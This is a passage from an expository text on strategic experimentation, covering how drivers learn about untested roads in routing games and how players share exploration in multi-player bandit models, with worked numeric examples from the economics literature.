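If costs are equal, the person who will benefit for longest goes first, because a test is still worthwhile for that person after it has stopped being worthwhile for everyone else. This argument relies on demanding backward reasoning, which players may not follow. *Volunteering a Public Service*, an experiment on this kind of game, found that participants did not treat the outcome of such reasoning as the obvious way to play. Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment, in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in about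 two thirds of those the investment came at the last moment.

A group can also set a deadline and choose someone at random if nobody has volunteered by then, but this can make people prefer not to know how burdensome the task would be for them. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, analyses this arrangement with two players. Suppose the deadline is ten minutes away and the task is equally likely to take a player 12 minutes or 48, for an average of 30. A player who does not know which would rather wait for the draw, at an expected loss of 25 minutes (ten of waiting plus half of 30), than do the task now. A player who has learned that it takes 12 minutes would rather do it now than wait and lose an expected 16. If the second player can see that the first has stayed ignorant, the second knows that the first will wait, so ignorance can shift the task onto someone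 else. With a long enough time limit, this advantage disappears and both players prefer to know.

Taking turns also works when drivers face a series of untested roads. When it is Ada's turn, the others expect Ada to test the new road, so they stay on the safe one. Ada expects them to stay and saves 5.3 minutes by going, so Ada has no reason to skip the turn, even without a threat from the others. Players in economists' slot-machine models can also take turns, but they must decide how long each should continue. The forty drivers only need to know whose turn it is. Over forty such roads, each driver would spend an average of 83.5 minutes per road, compared with 98.9 if they chose at random. A convention can also work, such as having whoever leaves home first test the road.

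A navigation service can pick the driver who tries the risky road. At a belief of 0.6, its advice is incentive compatible even if everyone will hear the result. The driver it sends to the risky road expects to spend 94.7 minutes by going and 100 by refusing. A driver it tells to stay expects to spend 83.2 minutes by staying and 155 by joining the experimenter. In *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, the planner picks the driver at random from those who know nothing about the road. The paper sets aside the alternative of giving them all the same advice to randomize, because that would make traffic less predictable. At beliefs just below the full-information cut-off of 0.57, the service also has to withhold some of the news.

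### Crowds in which no single driver matters

All of these solutions rely on drivers who look ahead and know that their own choice matters. In a very large crowd of short-sighted drivers, getting the information depends on whether ordinary traffic happens to produce it.

Whether anyone tries the risky road depends on how a bad road slows traffic. In the two-road model, travel time on a bad road is proportional to the traffic on it, so even a bad road takes almost no time when it is almost empty. Suppose the forty drivers were a continuous stream of the same total size. At a belief of 0.6, about 2% of the stream would take the risky road, and both roads would have an expected time of 49.2 minutes. Everyone would learn the road's condition without anyone meaning to explore. This cannot happen with forty separate drivers, because 2% of the traffic is 0.8 of a car, and even one driver alone on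 the risky road would expect a longer trip than on the other road.

If a bad road adds a fixed delay instead, the crowd learns nothing. In the earlier example with the 40-minute safe road, a short-sighted crowd with a belief of one quarter stays on the safe road every morning, because it expects the risky road to be slower even when empty.

### Where learning stops

Wu and Amin (2019) analyse this problem for general road networks in *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games*. In their model, a fixed but unknown condition, such as damage after a disaster, affects travel times on one or more roads. The same amount of traffic makes the trip every day, and each traveller is too small a part of it to affect anyone else. Travel times rise with traffic and vary at random from day to day. A public information service records the traffic and travel times on every road in use, updates the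 shared belief about the condition by Bayes' rule and announces it. Travellers then choose routes so that nobody expects another route to be faster (a Wardrop equilibrium).

The paper proves that beliefs and traffic settle with probability one. In the final state, which Wu and Amin call a rest point, nobody expects to save time by switching, and travellers know the true average time on every road they use, though they may still be wrong about the others.

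The proof starts from the fact that, under Bayes' rule, today's belief is the best forecast of tomorrow's. Because probabilities must also stay between zero and one, the belief eventually settles. Traffic depends continuously on the belief, so it settles too. After that, daily noisy measurements of the roads in use eventually rule out every condition that would give those roads travel times different from their actual ones. Empty roads produce no measurements, so a mistaken belief can keep travellers away from a road and prevent them from gathering the evidence that would correct it.

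In one example, everyone drives along the same first road and then chooses between two others. All three roads are undamaged. With full knowledge, the traffic splits evenly over the last two roads and the average cost is 11.5. But if travellers think there is at least a one-in-five chance that a particular one of those two is damaged, they all take the other, and the average cost is 12. Wu and Amin simulated a case in which travellers began 90% sure that no road was damaged and put a 10% chance on damage to that one. Some of them used it on the first day, when it happened to be unusually slow. Travellers then thought damage more likely, and nobody took the road again, so they got no further evidence about its condition.

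Wu and Amin also give conditions that guarantee travellers will end up on the routes they would choose with full knowledge. Any one of these is enough:

- Each possible condition produces different travel times on the roads in use, whatever the traffic pattern.
- Every road takes the same time when empty, whatever the condition. A closed lane can work this way, because it slows a busy road but not an empty one.
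- With full knowledge, travellers would use every road, whatever the condition.

The second condition explains why the continuous stream learned about the risky road in the two-road model. Learning also succeeded in Wu and Amin's example when they changed it so that damage no longer slowed an empty road.

*Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, a later paper by Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022), extends the analysis to a finite number of players who choose amounts, such as how much to produce. In its results, learning reaches the truth from every starting point only if every state where learning can settle reveals the truth. Otherwise somebody has to experiment. Under a standard condition on payoffs, small random departures from current behaviour are enough, so players do not have to try every strategy. For roads, Wu and Amin's suggestions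 include sensors, probe vehicles and rewards for drivers who explore.

The loss in the three-road example is only about 4%, but it can be far larger. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* compares the long-run cost of short-sighted routing with the lowest cost a planner could achieve. If a driver arrives in every period and each period counts for 99% as much as the one before, the worst-case ratio between them is more than 100. This ratio grows without limit as the future counts for more.

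### How changing traffic can restart it

Heavy traffic on the safe road can push even short-sighted drivers onto the risky one, as it did with sixty-six drivers in the two-road model. Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020) build on this effect in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*. Their travellers are again short-sighted and individually too small to affect traffic, and a new generation replaces them each day. Total traffic now varies randomly and independently from day to day, and travel times depend only on traffic and the unknown condition.

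In the simplest example, the safe road has travel time *x* when *x* units of traffic use it. The risky road's travel time is *x* if it is good and *x* + *a* if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Its expected travel time is therefore *a*/2 longer than the safe road's at the same level of traffic. While total traffic stays below *a*/2, everyone takes the safe road and learns nothing about the risky one. Once traffic rises above *a*/2, some drivers move to the risky road to avoid congestion, and their first trip reveals its condition. If traffic always stayed at *a*/4, nobody would ever try the risky road. Noise would not change this, because noisy measurements still come only from roads in use.

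Macault and colleagues say that strong learning occurs when travellers discover the true condition, and weak learning when they end up choosing the same routes as if they knew it, even if they remain unsure about roads they would not use anyway. Their theorem applies to series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, and requires every road's travel time to grow without limit as traffic approaches that road's capacity. Weak learning then occurs if total traffic sometimes comes arbitrarily close to the network's capacity, and strong learning occurs if total traffic can take any value from zero up to that capacity.

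As traffic grows, delays on the familiar roads eventually exceed any fixed penalty that travellers fear on the others, so they end up using every road. The stronger result requires the full range of traffic levels, because two conditions may produce the same travel time when a road is busy but different times when it is quiet.

The argument fails if the safe road never gets very slow. In another of the paper's examples, the safe road's cost never exceeds 1 and the risky road's expected cost is at least 5, so nobody tries the risky road, however heavy the traffic.

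Whether drivers learn also depends on the layout of the network. In the paper's example, there are two routes, each with one road that slows down with traffic and one that hardly does, and a link lets drivers combine the two roads that slow down. The link is useful only when traffic is light, since otherwise it takes drivers from one crowded road to another. It saves at most 1 unit of time if it is good and adds 10 if it is bad. If the two are equally likely, nobody tries the link in light traffic because the risk is too great, or in heavy traffic because it wouldn't help even if it were good. Macault and colleagues prove that for any network that is not series-parallel, some capacities and travel times make learning fail, however much traffic varies.

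When learning does succeed, the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes. In the simplest example, suppose that traffic follows an exponential distribution with an average of *a*/4, so small values are common and large ones rare. Traffic then exceeds *a*/2 on about 14% of mornings, so the first drivers reach the risky road after about 7 mornings on average. If average traffic is half as heavy, the expected wait is about 55 mornings.

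## The economists' model: exploring with a slot machine of unknown quality

In the two-road model, a single trip reveals the condition of the road, but evidence often comes more slowly. A health authority testing a new drug may treat many patients before it sees a cure, and it must keep deciding whether to continue. Economists model this problem with slot machines. Each player has a safe machine that pays a known amount and a risky one whose average payout is unknown. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, so everyone can learn from one player's results. The model has no congestion.

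Economists call this choice a two-armed bandit problem, because a slot machine is also known as a one-armed bandit. Bolton and Harris were the first to analyse it with several players. In their model, the risky option pays a continuous stream of money that varies at random around an unknown average. Good and bad news arrive all the time, so the players' belief moves up and down in tiny steps. Besides free-riding, they identified an opposing force called the encouragement effect, which makes players explore more because good news may lead others to explore later. The mathematics is so difficult that they considered only symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy.

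In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) replaced the continuous stream with occasional large prizes that only a good option can pay. This change let them solve the model exactly and study equilibria in which the players divide the experimentation unequally.

### A belief that falls until somebody succeeds

In this model, the safe option pays *s* per second. A bad risky option never pays anything. A good one pays prizes at random times, λ per second on average, and its average payoff per second, *g*, is higher than *s*. The players see one another's choices and prizes, so they share the same belief *p* that the risky option is good. After the first prize, everyone knows the risky option is good and uses it for the rest of the game, so the players' decision is difficult only before then.

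*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tests the model in a laboratory, with numbers that also make a good example. The safe option pays 10 points per second. A good risky option pays 2,500 points once every 100 seconds on average (λ = 1/100), or 25 points per second. The players start with a belief of 0.5 that the risky option is good. The game ends at a random time, after 120 seconds on average. In the theory, the game never ends, but players discount later payoffs at a rate *r*. The random end has the same effect as *r* = 1/120, because later payoffs are less likely to arrive.

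To measure exploration, we can count player-seconds, where one player-second is one player using the risky option for one second. A good option goes *A* player-seconds without paying a prize with probability e^(−λ*A*), and a bad one always does. By Bayes' rule, a starting belief *p*₀ therefore falls to

*p* = *p*₀e^(−λ*A*) / (*p*₀e^(−λ*A*) + 1 − *p*₀).

In the example, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after 41 player-seconds without a prize and to 0.27 after 100. Two players exploring together reach these beliefs in half the time one player takes. If everyone stays on the safe option, the belief does not change.

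Players can also divide their effort between the two options. A health authority, for instance, might give the new drug to 30% of its patients and the established drug to the rest. A player who puts 30% of their effort into the risky option for ten seconds adds three player-seconds.

### What a second of exploring costs and what it is worth

At a belief *p*, the risky option pays an average of *gp* per second, so exploring has a cost of

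*c*(*p*) = *s* − *gp*.

In the example, this is 10 − 25*p*. A player who cared only about the present would explore when the belief was above 0.4 and stop when it fell below. At a belief of 0.3, exploring gives up 2.5 points per second.

The benefit of exploring depends on how well the player can expect to do later. Let *u*(*p*) be a player's expected payoff over the rest of the game, expressed as an average per second, so that someone who always stays on the safe option has a *u* of 10. Keller and colleagues write the benefit of exploring as

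*b*(*p*, *u*) = λ*p*[*g* − *u*(*p*)]/*r* − λ*p*(1 − *p*)*u*′(*p*)/*r*.

The first term is the value of a possible success. Successes arrive at an expected rate of λ*p* per second, and a success raises the player's payoff from *u* to *g*. Dividing by *r* converts a gain per second into a total. With 120 seconds left on average, one extra point per second is worth 120 points. The second term is the loss when no success comes and the belief falls, where *u*′ is the rate at which the expected payoff changes with the belief.

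A Bellman equation splits a long decision problem into a choice for the present moment and the value of everything that follows. Suppose the other players are putting a total effort of *K* into the risky option, and this player adds an effort *k* between 0 and 1. The player's Bellman equation is

*u*(*p*) = *s* + *K* *b*(*p*, *u*) + max *k*[*b*(*p*, *u*) − *c*(*p*)].

The player receives the safe payoff, the benefit of the information that others produce, and the net gain from their own exploring. The player chooses *k* to maximize this net gain. They put full effort into the risky option if the benefit of their own exploring exceeds its cost, and none if the benefit is smaller. If the two are equal, any division of effort is equally good.

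For example, solving the equation for a lone player with a belief of 0.3 gives an expected payoff of 10.36 points per second. The chance of a success is worth 5.27 points per second, and the falling belief takes away 2.41, so the net benefit is 2.86. This is more than the 2.5 points per second the player gives up by exploring, so the player continues.

A lone player stops when *u* has fallen to 10. A lower belief cannot reduce *u* any further, because the safe option still pays 10, so the second term of the benefit is zero. The benefit is then 0.01*p* × 15 × 120, or 18*p*. It equals the cost of 10 − 25*p* when *p* is 10/43, or about 0.233, which is well below the short-sighted player's cut-off of 0.4.

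### How long a group should explore

When players cooperate to maximize their total payoff, they count what a discovery is worth to all of them. With two players, a second of exploring at the stopping point has a benefit of 36*p* instead of 18*p*, but it still costs 10 − 25*p*. The two are equal at a belief of 10/61, or 0.164. The general formula for *N* cooperating players is

*p*\*_N = *rs* / ((*r* + *N*λ)(*g* − *s*) + *rs*).

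The cut-off falls as the group grows, because more players can use a discovery. It is also lower when players are more patient and when the safe option pays less.

Above this cut-off, all the players should put their full effort into the risky option, and below it they should all stop. They should explore together because each second a player explores gives up the same payoff and produces the same information, and getting the information sooner is better.

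| Players cooperating | Cut-off | Player-seconds without a success before they stop | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 119 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.164 | 163 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.127 | 193 | 14% |

The last column is the probability that a good option pays nothing during all those player-seconds. This probability holds only if the game lasts long enough for the players to reach their cut-off. A lone player needs 119 seconds to reach it, two players exploring together need 81, and three need 64. A larger group should therefore explore more in total, but it finishes sooner.

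Hoelzemann and Klein report lower cut-offs for cooperating groups, 0.103 for two players and 0.054 for three, but these do not follow from the formula, which their paper also gives. They appear to come from using *N*² in place of *N*.

### Why self-interested players stop too soon

Economists usually look for the Markov perfect equilibria of this game. In such an equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current shared belief, so players cannot reward or punish one another for what they did earlier. Each player's strategy is also a best reply to the others' at every belief they might reach.

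Keller and colleagues prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient. Suppose two players try to follow the cooperative plan. As the belief approaches 0.164, a player who explores for a second gives up 5.9 points and produces 5.9 points of benefit, which the two players share equally. Exploring is just worthwhile for the pair, but each player would be giving up 5.9 points to gain 2.95.

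In fact, the plan would break down much earlier. To see when, consider a player who stays on the safe option while one other player explores. This player's whole gain over the safe payoff comes from the other's exploring. A second explorer would produce the same amount of information, so the gain also measures the benefit of joining in. The player should therefore join only if

*u*(*p*) − *s* > *c*(*p*).

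With *N* − 1 others exploring, the right-hand side becomes (*N* − 1)*c*(*p*), because each of those explorers contributes only a share of the same gain. Under the cooperative plan for two players, this condition fails at beliefs below about 0.34, so each player would stop exploring long before the belief reached 0.164.

A player who stops exploring also keeps the other's help. With only one player exploring, the belief falls more slowly, so a partner whose choices depend only on the belief explores for longer.

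The inefficiency has two parts: the players can explore too little in total, and they can explore too slowly. The total is easy to find if the players switch between exploring and resting only a finite number of times. One player must then be the last to explore. With nobody else left to explore, this player faces the same decision as a lone player and stops at a belief of 0.233.

The total is therefore about 119 player-seconds however many people play. The efficient total is 163 with two players and 193 with three. If the game lasts long enough, three self-interested players abandon a good option 30% of the time, which they could reduce to 14% by cooperating. Adding players makes exploration more valuable to the group but doesn't increase the total amount of exploration in these equilibria.

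How quickly the players complete these 119 player-seconds depends on how they divide the work.

### Equal players who hold back

Suppose that all players must behave alike. At a belief of 0.3, two players have the same problem as the forty drivers, because each would explore if the other rested and rest if the other explored. Each can put part of their effort into the risky option instead of choosing at random.

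Keller and colleagues show that there is exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. At intermediate beliefs, each player puts in just enough effort to make the others indifferent between exploring and resting. This effort is

*k*(*p*) = (*u*(*p*) − *s*) / ((*N* − 1)*c*(*p*)).

In the two-player example, both players explore at full effort until the belief falls to 0.354. As it falls further, each puts less of their effort into the risky option, about 45% at 0.33, 16% at 0.30 and less than 1% at 0.25.

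Learning therefore slows sharply. If no success comes, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.354 in about 30 seconds and reaches 0.30 after another 35. It then takes more than six minutes to reach 0.25, although the average game lasts only two minutes. As Hörner and Skrzypacz note, the belief approaches the lone player's cut-off but never reaches it. Given enough time, these players would come close to the full 119 player-seconds, but most games would end first.

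With a third player, the others would start holding back sooner, at a belief of about 0.37. Once the players are dividing their effort, each one's expected payoff at a given belief is the same whether the group has two, three or more players. An extra player could supply more information, but the others reduce their own effort enough to cancel the gain.

### Why the players must swap roles

Players can do better if they don't all behave alike. Keller and colleagues also study equilibria in which each player either explores at full effort or rests. In these equilibria, with two players and a finite number of switches, both players explore while they are optimistic, then exactly one explores, and finally neither does.

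Suppose Ben agrees to do all the exploring in the middle phase. He explores at every belief above 0.233, while Ada stops earlier and free-rides. With Ben exploring, Ada should explore only while her gain over the safe payoff exceeds the cost. Both are 1.65 points per second at a belief of 0.334, so she explores above that belief and rests below it.

But this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because Ben would rather rest and let Ada explore. Just above 0.334, he expects a payoff only 0.74 points per second better than the safe one, because he will soon have to give up points to do a lot of exploring himself. If he joined Ada while she was still exploring, he would give up 1.65 points per second, which is more than the information is worth to him.

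If Ben is to do the final stretch, Ada must therefore explore alone for a while before it. In the most unequal equilibrium, the players proceed as follows until someone succeeds:

- From a belief of 0.5 down to 0.355, both explore. This takes about 30 seconds.
- From 0.355 to 0.334, Ada explores alone for about 9 seconds while Ben rests.
- From 0.334 to 0.233, Ben explores alone for about 50 seconds while Ada rests.
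- Below 0.233, neither explores.

Ada explores for 39 seconds in total and Ben for 80. At the start, Ada expects to average 14.29 points per second over the whole game, and Ben expects 13.86. In the symmetric equilibrium both would expect 13.89, so Ben loses a little from the unequal arrangement and Ada gains much more. Their average of 14.07 is still below the 14.29 each would expect from full cooperation. A player without a partner would expect 13.51.

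The players can also swap more often. Keller and colleagues prove that sharing the burden of exploring more equally raises the average payoff, because both players are then willing to explore together longer. The improvement is small in the example. With very frequent swaps, both would explore until the belief fell to 0.346 instead of 0.355, and the pair would finish their 119 player-seconds about two seconds sooner.

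With more than two players, the number of explorers falls one at a time, and players may have to switch between exploring and waiting several times. In every such equilibrium with finitely many switches, the last explorer still stops at the same cut-off as a lone player.

The players need to swap only if they are sufficiently alike. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) study two players who explore with different technologies. They find that the total amount of exploration is the same in every Markov perfect equilibrium, but the expected time needed to learn the truth can differ. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) instead let the players' safe payoffs differ. They show that each player can keep to a single cut-off, without swapping, if and only if the difference is large enough. The player with the better safe option then explores less. They suggest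 this as a reason why innovations often come from startups rather than established market leaders, who have more to lose by leaving their current business.

In the example, a fairly small difference between the safe options is enough. If Ada's safe option paid at least 10.8 points per second while Ben's still paid 10, Ada would give up more by exploring, and she would stop at a belief of about 0.358 or higher. At those beliefs, Ben is still willing to explore alongside her. He could then do all the remaining exploring himself, until the belief fell to 0.233.

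### Ever shorter turns

All these equilibria stop at 0.233 because somebody has to be the last to explore. Keller and colleagues found that two identical players can explore below this cut-off if there is no last turn. Ada explores until the belief has fallen by a small amount, then Ben explores until it has fallen by a smaller amount, and so on, with infinitely many turns in a finite time.

Each player has a reason to complete every turn. If Ada stops early, the belief does not fall to the level at which Ben's turn begins, so Ben does nothing and Ada loses the benefit of his next turn. The payoff a player gives up in each turn is small enough for that benefit to outweigh it.

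In this way, the players can bring the belief as close as they like to the efficient cut-off of 0.164. They would then explore for almost 163 player-seconds in total and abandon a good option only about 20% of the time. The outcome is still inefficient because only one of them explores at a time, so lowering the belief from 0.233 to 0.164 takes about 44 seconds instead of the 22 that two players exploring together would need.

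This solution is unrealistic because it requires players to change roles infinitely often within a minute. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, point out that these equilibria have no equivalent when players can change their choices only at fixed intervals, however short. They also show that players can instead overcome some or all of the free-riding by responding to one another's past actions.

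### When good news brings others back

The encouragement effect can keep a player exploring at beliefs where a lone player would stop. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, explain that the effect occurs only if exploring now makes others more likely to explore later and their results are useful to the player who went first.

Suppose Ada and Ben have both stopped at a belief of 0.233, and Ada considers trying a little longer. If she succeeds, Ben will return to the risky option, but her success has already proved that the option is good, so she has nothing left to learn from him. If she does not succeed, the belief falls further and Ben stays away. Ada gains nothing from Ben's presence in either case, so she stops where she would have stopped alone. The 2005 model therefore has no encouragement effect in any equilibrium with finitely many switches.

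The effect returns when a success makes the players more confident that an option is good, but not certain. In Keller and Rady's model, a bad option also pays prizes, but less often than a good one, so further results remain useful after a success.

Suppose a bad option gives the same 2,500 points as a good one, but only every 500 seconds on average. That is 5 points per second, which is still worse than the safe option. A success is now five times as likely from a good option as from a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the option is good by five. Under Keller and Rady's formulas, the cut-off is 0.157 for a lone player and 0.120 for two cooperating players.

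If Ada succeeds when the belief is 0.157, the belief jumps to 0.48. The risky option then pays more on average than the safe one, so Ben uses it too. The option still has about an even chance of being bad, so Ada benefits from seeing his results. This makes a success worth more to her than to a lone player, which gives her a reason to keep exploring below 0.157.

Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model, at least one player keeps experimenting past the cut-off at which a lone player would stop. For everyone to stop at that cut-off, a success there would have to be worth no more to a player in a group than to a player alone. But it is worth more, because a player in a group can also learn from what the others do after the success.

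The encouragement effect reduces the inefficiency but does not remove it. In the example's symmetric equilibrium, two players stop exploring between 0.120 and 0.157, which is later than a lone player would but still too early for the group. A larger group strengthens both the encouragement effect and the temptation to free-ride. In this model, too, players cannot all keep to a single cut-off, so they again change roles in asymmetric equilibria.

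The encouragement effect also depends on players caring about when information arrives. Bolton and Harris explain that a player explores more now to get the others' results sooner. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) study players who don't discount the future and receive a little outside information. These players still free-ride, but they show no encouragement effect because they gain nothing from getting the others' results sooner.

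So far, good news has settled whether the option is good. Hörner and Skrzypacz also describe the opposite case, in which a bad option occasionally causes a damaging breakdown and a good one never does. For example, a new type of machine might run well for months before a dangerous fault appears. As the players explore without a breakdown, their belief that the option is good rises.

This reversal creates an encouragement effect even though a single breakdown settles the question. Suppose the belief is just below the level at which the others will start exploring. If nobody explores, it stays there. But if one player explores for a short time without a breakdown, the belief can rise enough for the others to join in, and that player can then learn from their experience. The player may therefore be willing to start at a belief where a player with no one else to learn from would not. Once the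 others are exploring, however, the same player is tempted to stop and let them continue. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the group begins exploring at lower beliefs than a lone player would, but still explores less than would be best for everyone.

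## When players can respond to past conduct or hide their results

In the equilibria of the previous section, players choose based only on the current belief and see all of one another's results. Changing either assumption can increase exploration and can remove the phase in which one player explores while the other waits.

### Punishing a player who rests

Hörner and colleagues keep the results public but let players respond to everything that has happened. Players can change their choices only at fixed intervals, which may be very short. Hörner and colleagues look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which every player does the best they can after any history, given their beliefs. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

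The best equilibria have two phases. In the normal phase, everyone explores as long as the belief is above a low cut-off. If one player stops exploring too early, the group enters a punishment phase, in which everyone stays on the safe option unless they are almost certain that the risky one is good. A random draw that all players see determines when the normal phase resumes. A player who breaks the rules of the punishment phase prolongs it.

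The punishment leaves the player who rested with no one else's exploration to free-ride on. That player can still explore alone, so the punishment can never leave them worse off than someone without partners. In the previous section's example, the safe option gives 10 points per second and a good risky one averages 25. At a belief of 0.3, Ada saves 2.5 points by resting for a second. After that second, she can expect 10.80 points per second if she and Ben explore together until the belief falls to 0.233, but only 10.36, the same as a lone player, under the harshest punishment. With 120 seconds left on average, she would lose about 53 points to save 2.5.

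Ben has to be willing to punish her. At a belief of 0.3, he would rather explore alone than have nobody explore. He stays on the safe option because he expects the two of them to resume exploring together later, and starting early would delay that.

If the threat works at every belief down to the efficient cut-off, a player who rests makes the others stop exploring too. Each player therefore weighs what they lose by exploring against the information the whole group produces. A planner makes the same comparison, so free-riding disappears.

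### Where the threat is weakest

The threat is weakest just above the belief at which exploration is due to end, because the player has little left to lose. Whether the threat still works there depends on how news arrives.

In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs vary continuously at random (a diffusion). Just above the cut-off, the belief is about as likely to rise as to fall, so there is always a good chance that the group will continue exploring, and a player who rests gives up that chance. If the intervals become 100 times shorter, resting for one interval saves a hundredth as much, but the typical movement of the belief shrinks only to a tenth. When the intervals are short enough, a player who rests therefore loses more than they save.

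The others would also carry out the threat, because the belief moves so little in one interval that it almost certainly stays below the lone player's cut-off, where nobody wants to explore if the others don't. Hörner and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium approaches the efficient outcome as the intervals shrink, provided the payoffs include an informative diffusion, however slight.

If news comes only as occasional prizes, a prize is unlikely in any short interval. As the interval gets shorter, the player's loss from resting shrinks as fast as the saving, so the loss may be too small to deter resting. A prize can also make players so optimistic that they all want to explore regardless of who rested, which weakens the punishment.

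One of the paper's examples has five players and a bad option that pays prizes a fifth as often as a good one. A lone player would stop at a belief of 0.455, a planner at 0.270, and the group in its best equilibrium at 0.399. Adding a very slightly informative diffusion would lower the group's cut-off to about 0.270. For the previous section's two-player example, in which a bad option also paid prizes, the paper's formula gives a cut-off of 0.152, hardly better than a lone player's 0.157 and well above the efficient 0.120.

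Prizes alone can support the efficient outcome if each one is weak evidence. A prize that arrives when the belief is at the efficient cut-off must not raise it above the lone player's cut-off, so that the others can still punish by staying on the safe option. This condition is easier to meet when there are more players or when players are more patient.

### Why one conclusive success limits the threat

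When a single success proves that the risky option is good, players cannot punish anyone for resting in the last interval of exploration. Suppose Ada rests in that interval. If Ben succeeds, both of them will use the risky option for the rest of the game. If he does not, the belief falls below the cut-off and both stop, as they would have done anyway. Her resting does not affect Ben's later conduct, so she explores only if it would be worthwhile for her alone. Exploration therefore cannot continue once the belief falls below the lone player's cut-off of 0.233.

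At higher beliefs, Ada still stands to lose some of Ben's exploring, so the threat works. As the intervals shrink, the best equilibrium has both players explore at full effort until their belief falls from 0.5 to 0.233, then stop together. They complete their 119 player-seconds of exploring in about 60 seconds, compared with 89 seconds in the most unequal equilibrium of the previous section. Each expects 14.16 points per second, compared with an average of 14.07 in that equilibrium and 14.29 under full cooperation.

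Their total is still below the efficient 163 player-seconds, so they learn too little. A third player would shorten the exploration to about 40 seconds without adding to the total. In this model, the phase with a lone experimenter depends on the assumption that players ignore past conduct, but the total falls short with or without that assumption.

Hörner and colleagues expect efficiency to be possible when news comes as breakdowns, but do not prove it. At the efficient cut-off, the belief would stay in the range where a lone player would not explore, whether or not a breakdown occurred. The others could therefore always punish by staying on the safe option.

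All of these equilibria require players to notice who rested, agree on what counts as resting too early, and hold back together afterwards. Players must also react quickly, because the results hold only when the time intervals are short enough. Hörner and colleagues caution that other ways of dividing up time might give different results.

### Private results and a delayed report

In the two-road model, hiding a result let the experimenter keep a good road to themselves. Slot machines do not get crowded, so here privacy can help only by changing what players believe about one another's results.

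*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) studies two players who choose at the same time in each period. One success proves that the risky option is good. If results are public, then in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the players threaten to do, the number of failed trials before they stop differs by at most one from the number a lone player would make. They can exceed the lone player's number because both may try the option in the last period. The published version (Heidhues et al., 2015) shows that even a mediator who coordinates the players' choices cannot get them to explore below the lone player's cut-off.

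Suppose that each player sees the other's choices but not the results. The players can send each other messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. Neither player has a reason to lie. After a success, Ada knows that the option is good and will use it whatever Ben does, so she loses nothing by telling him. If she falsely claimed a success, Ben would use the risky option forever, whatever his own results, and she could no longer learn anything from his choices. The players can therefore reproduce any equilibrium that exists with public results.

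The two players can do better by delaying their reports. Both explore for as long as a planner would want, without revealing anything, and then each reports whether they have succeeded. If neither has, both stop. A player who has already succeeded is willing to keep quiet until then, because the other's choices no longer matter to them.

Heidhues and colleagues give two versions of this equilibrium, which differ in what Ben concludes if Ada rests before the report.

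In the first version, he concludes that she has already succeeded and must have rested by mistake. He uses the risky option from then on and reports nothing, so Ada learns nothing more from him. He cannot draw this conclusion in the first period, when she has not yet tried the option, so the equilibrium requires the players to start out fairly optimistic. But if periods are short enough, it exists at any starting belief above the efficient cut-off.

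The paper concedes that Ben's reasoning may not be fully convincing, since a player who knows that the risky option is good has no reason to leave it. In the second version, Ben instead concludes that all of Ada's trials have failed. Resting then no longer stops him from learning or reporting, so the players need another reason to keep exploring. If they start out optimistic enough, they keep exploring because each sees only their own failures and so loses confidence more slowly than if they shared their results.

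Suppose that Ada and Ben start the previous section's game with a belief of 0.7, and that periods are very short. A planner would have both of them explore for about 124 seconds, after which their combined failures would lower the belief to 0.164. But Ada has seen only her own failures, so her belief is still just above 0.40. Above 0.40, the risky option yields more points on average than the safe one, so resting would immediately lose her points. By the time they report, they have explored for a total of 248 player-seconds, compared with 204 if results had been public. This lowers the chance of abandoning a good option from 13% to 8%.

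This version works in the example for starting beliefs above about 0.69. The players need little reasoning, since exploring is immediately worthwhile and the report can be a simple yes or no, but they have to agree in advance when to report. The general result in the published version also requires that the chance of success in any one period not be too high.

### Exploring to look successful

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) consider the case without messages. Two players take turns, and each sees the other's choices but not the results. A player who succeeds will keep using the risky option, so one who has only failed may also keep using it to look successful. The paper is a revised version of their December 2025 paper, which uses the same model.

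Suppose the safe option gives 0 points and each trial of the risky one deducts 1 point. A good risky option returns 4 points half the time, and a bad one never returns anything. Ada and Ben each choose once per period, Ada first. After every period there is an 80% chance of another, so on average four more follow.

At a belief *p*, Ada expects to lose 1 − 2*p* points on a trial. She succeeds with probability *p*/2 and then gains an average of one point in each later period, or 4 in total. The information is therefore worth 2*p* points to her. The expected loss equals the value of the information at a belief of 0.25, the lone player's cut-off.

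Now suppose Ben will try the option once more if Ada does, but otherwise both will stop. With probability *p*/4, the option is good and she fails but he succeeds. She then sees him continue in the next period and can return to the risky option one period later. This delay reduces her expected gain from 4 points to 3.2, so the chance of learning from him adds 0.8*p* to the value of her trial. She breaks even when 1 − 2*p* equals 2.8*p*, at a belief of 0.208.

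Renault and colleagues call this the encouragement cut-off. Let *c* be the cost of a trial, *g* the average net gain from using a good option once, λ its chance of success on each trial, and δ the weight on the next period relative to the current one (0.8 in the example). The cut-off is then

*c*(1 − δ) / (*c*(1 − δ) + *g*(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))).

The difference between 0.208 and 0.25 gives Ada a reason to bluff. Suppose the players start with a belief of 0.36. If results were public, one of them would try the option once. A failure would lower their belief to 0.22, and both would stop.

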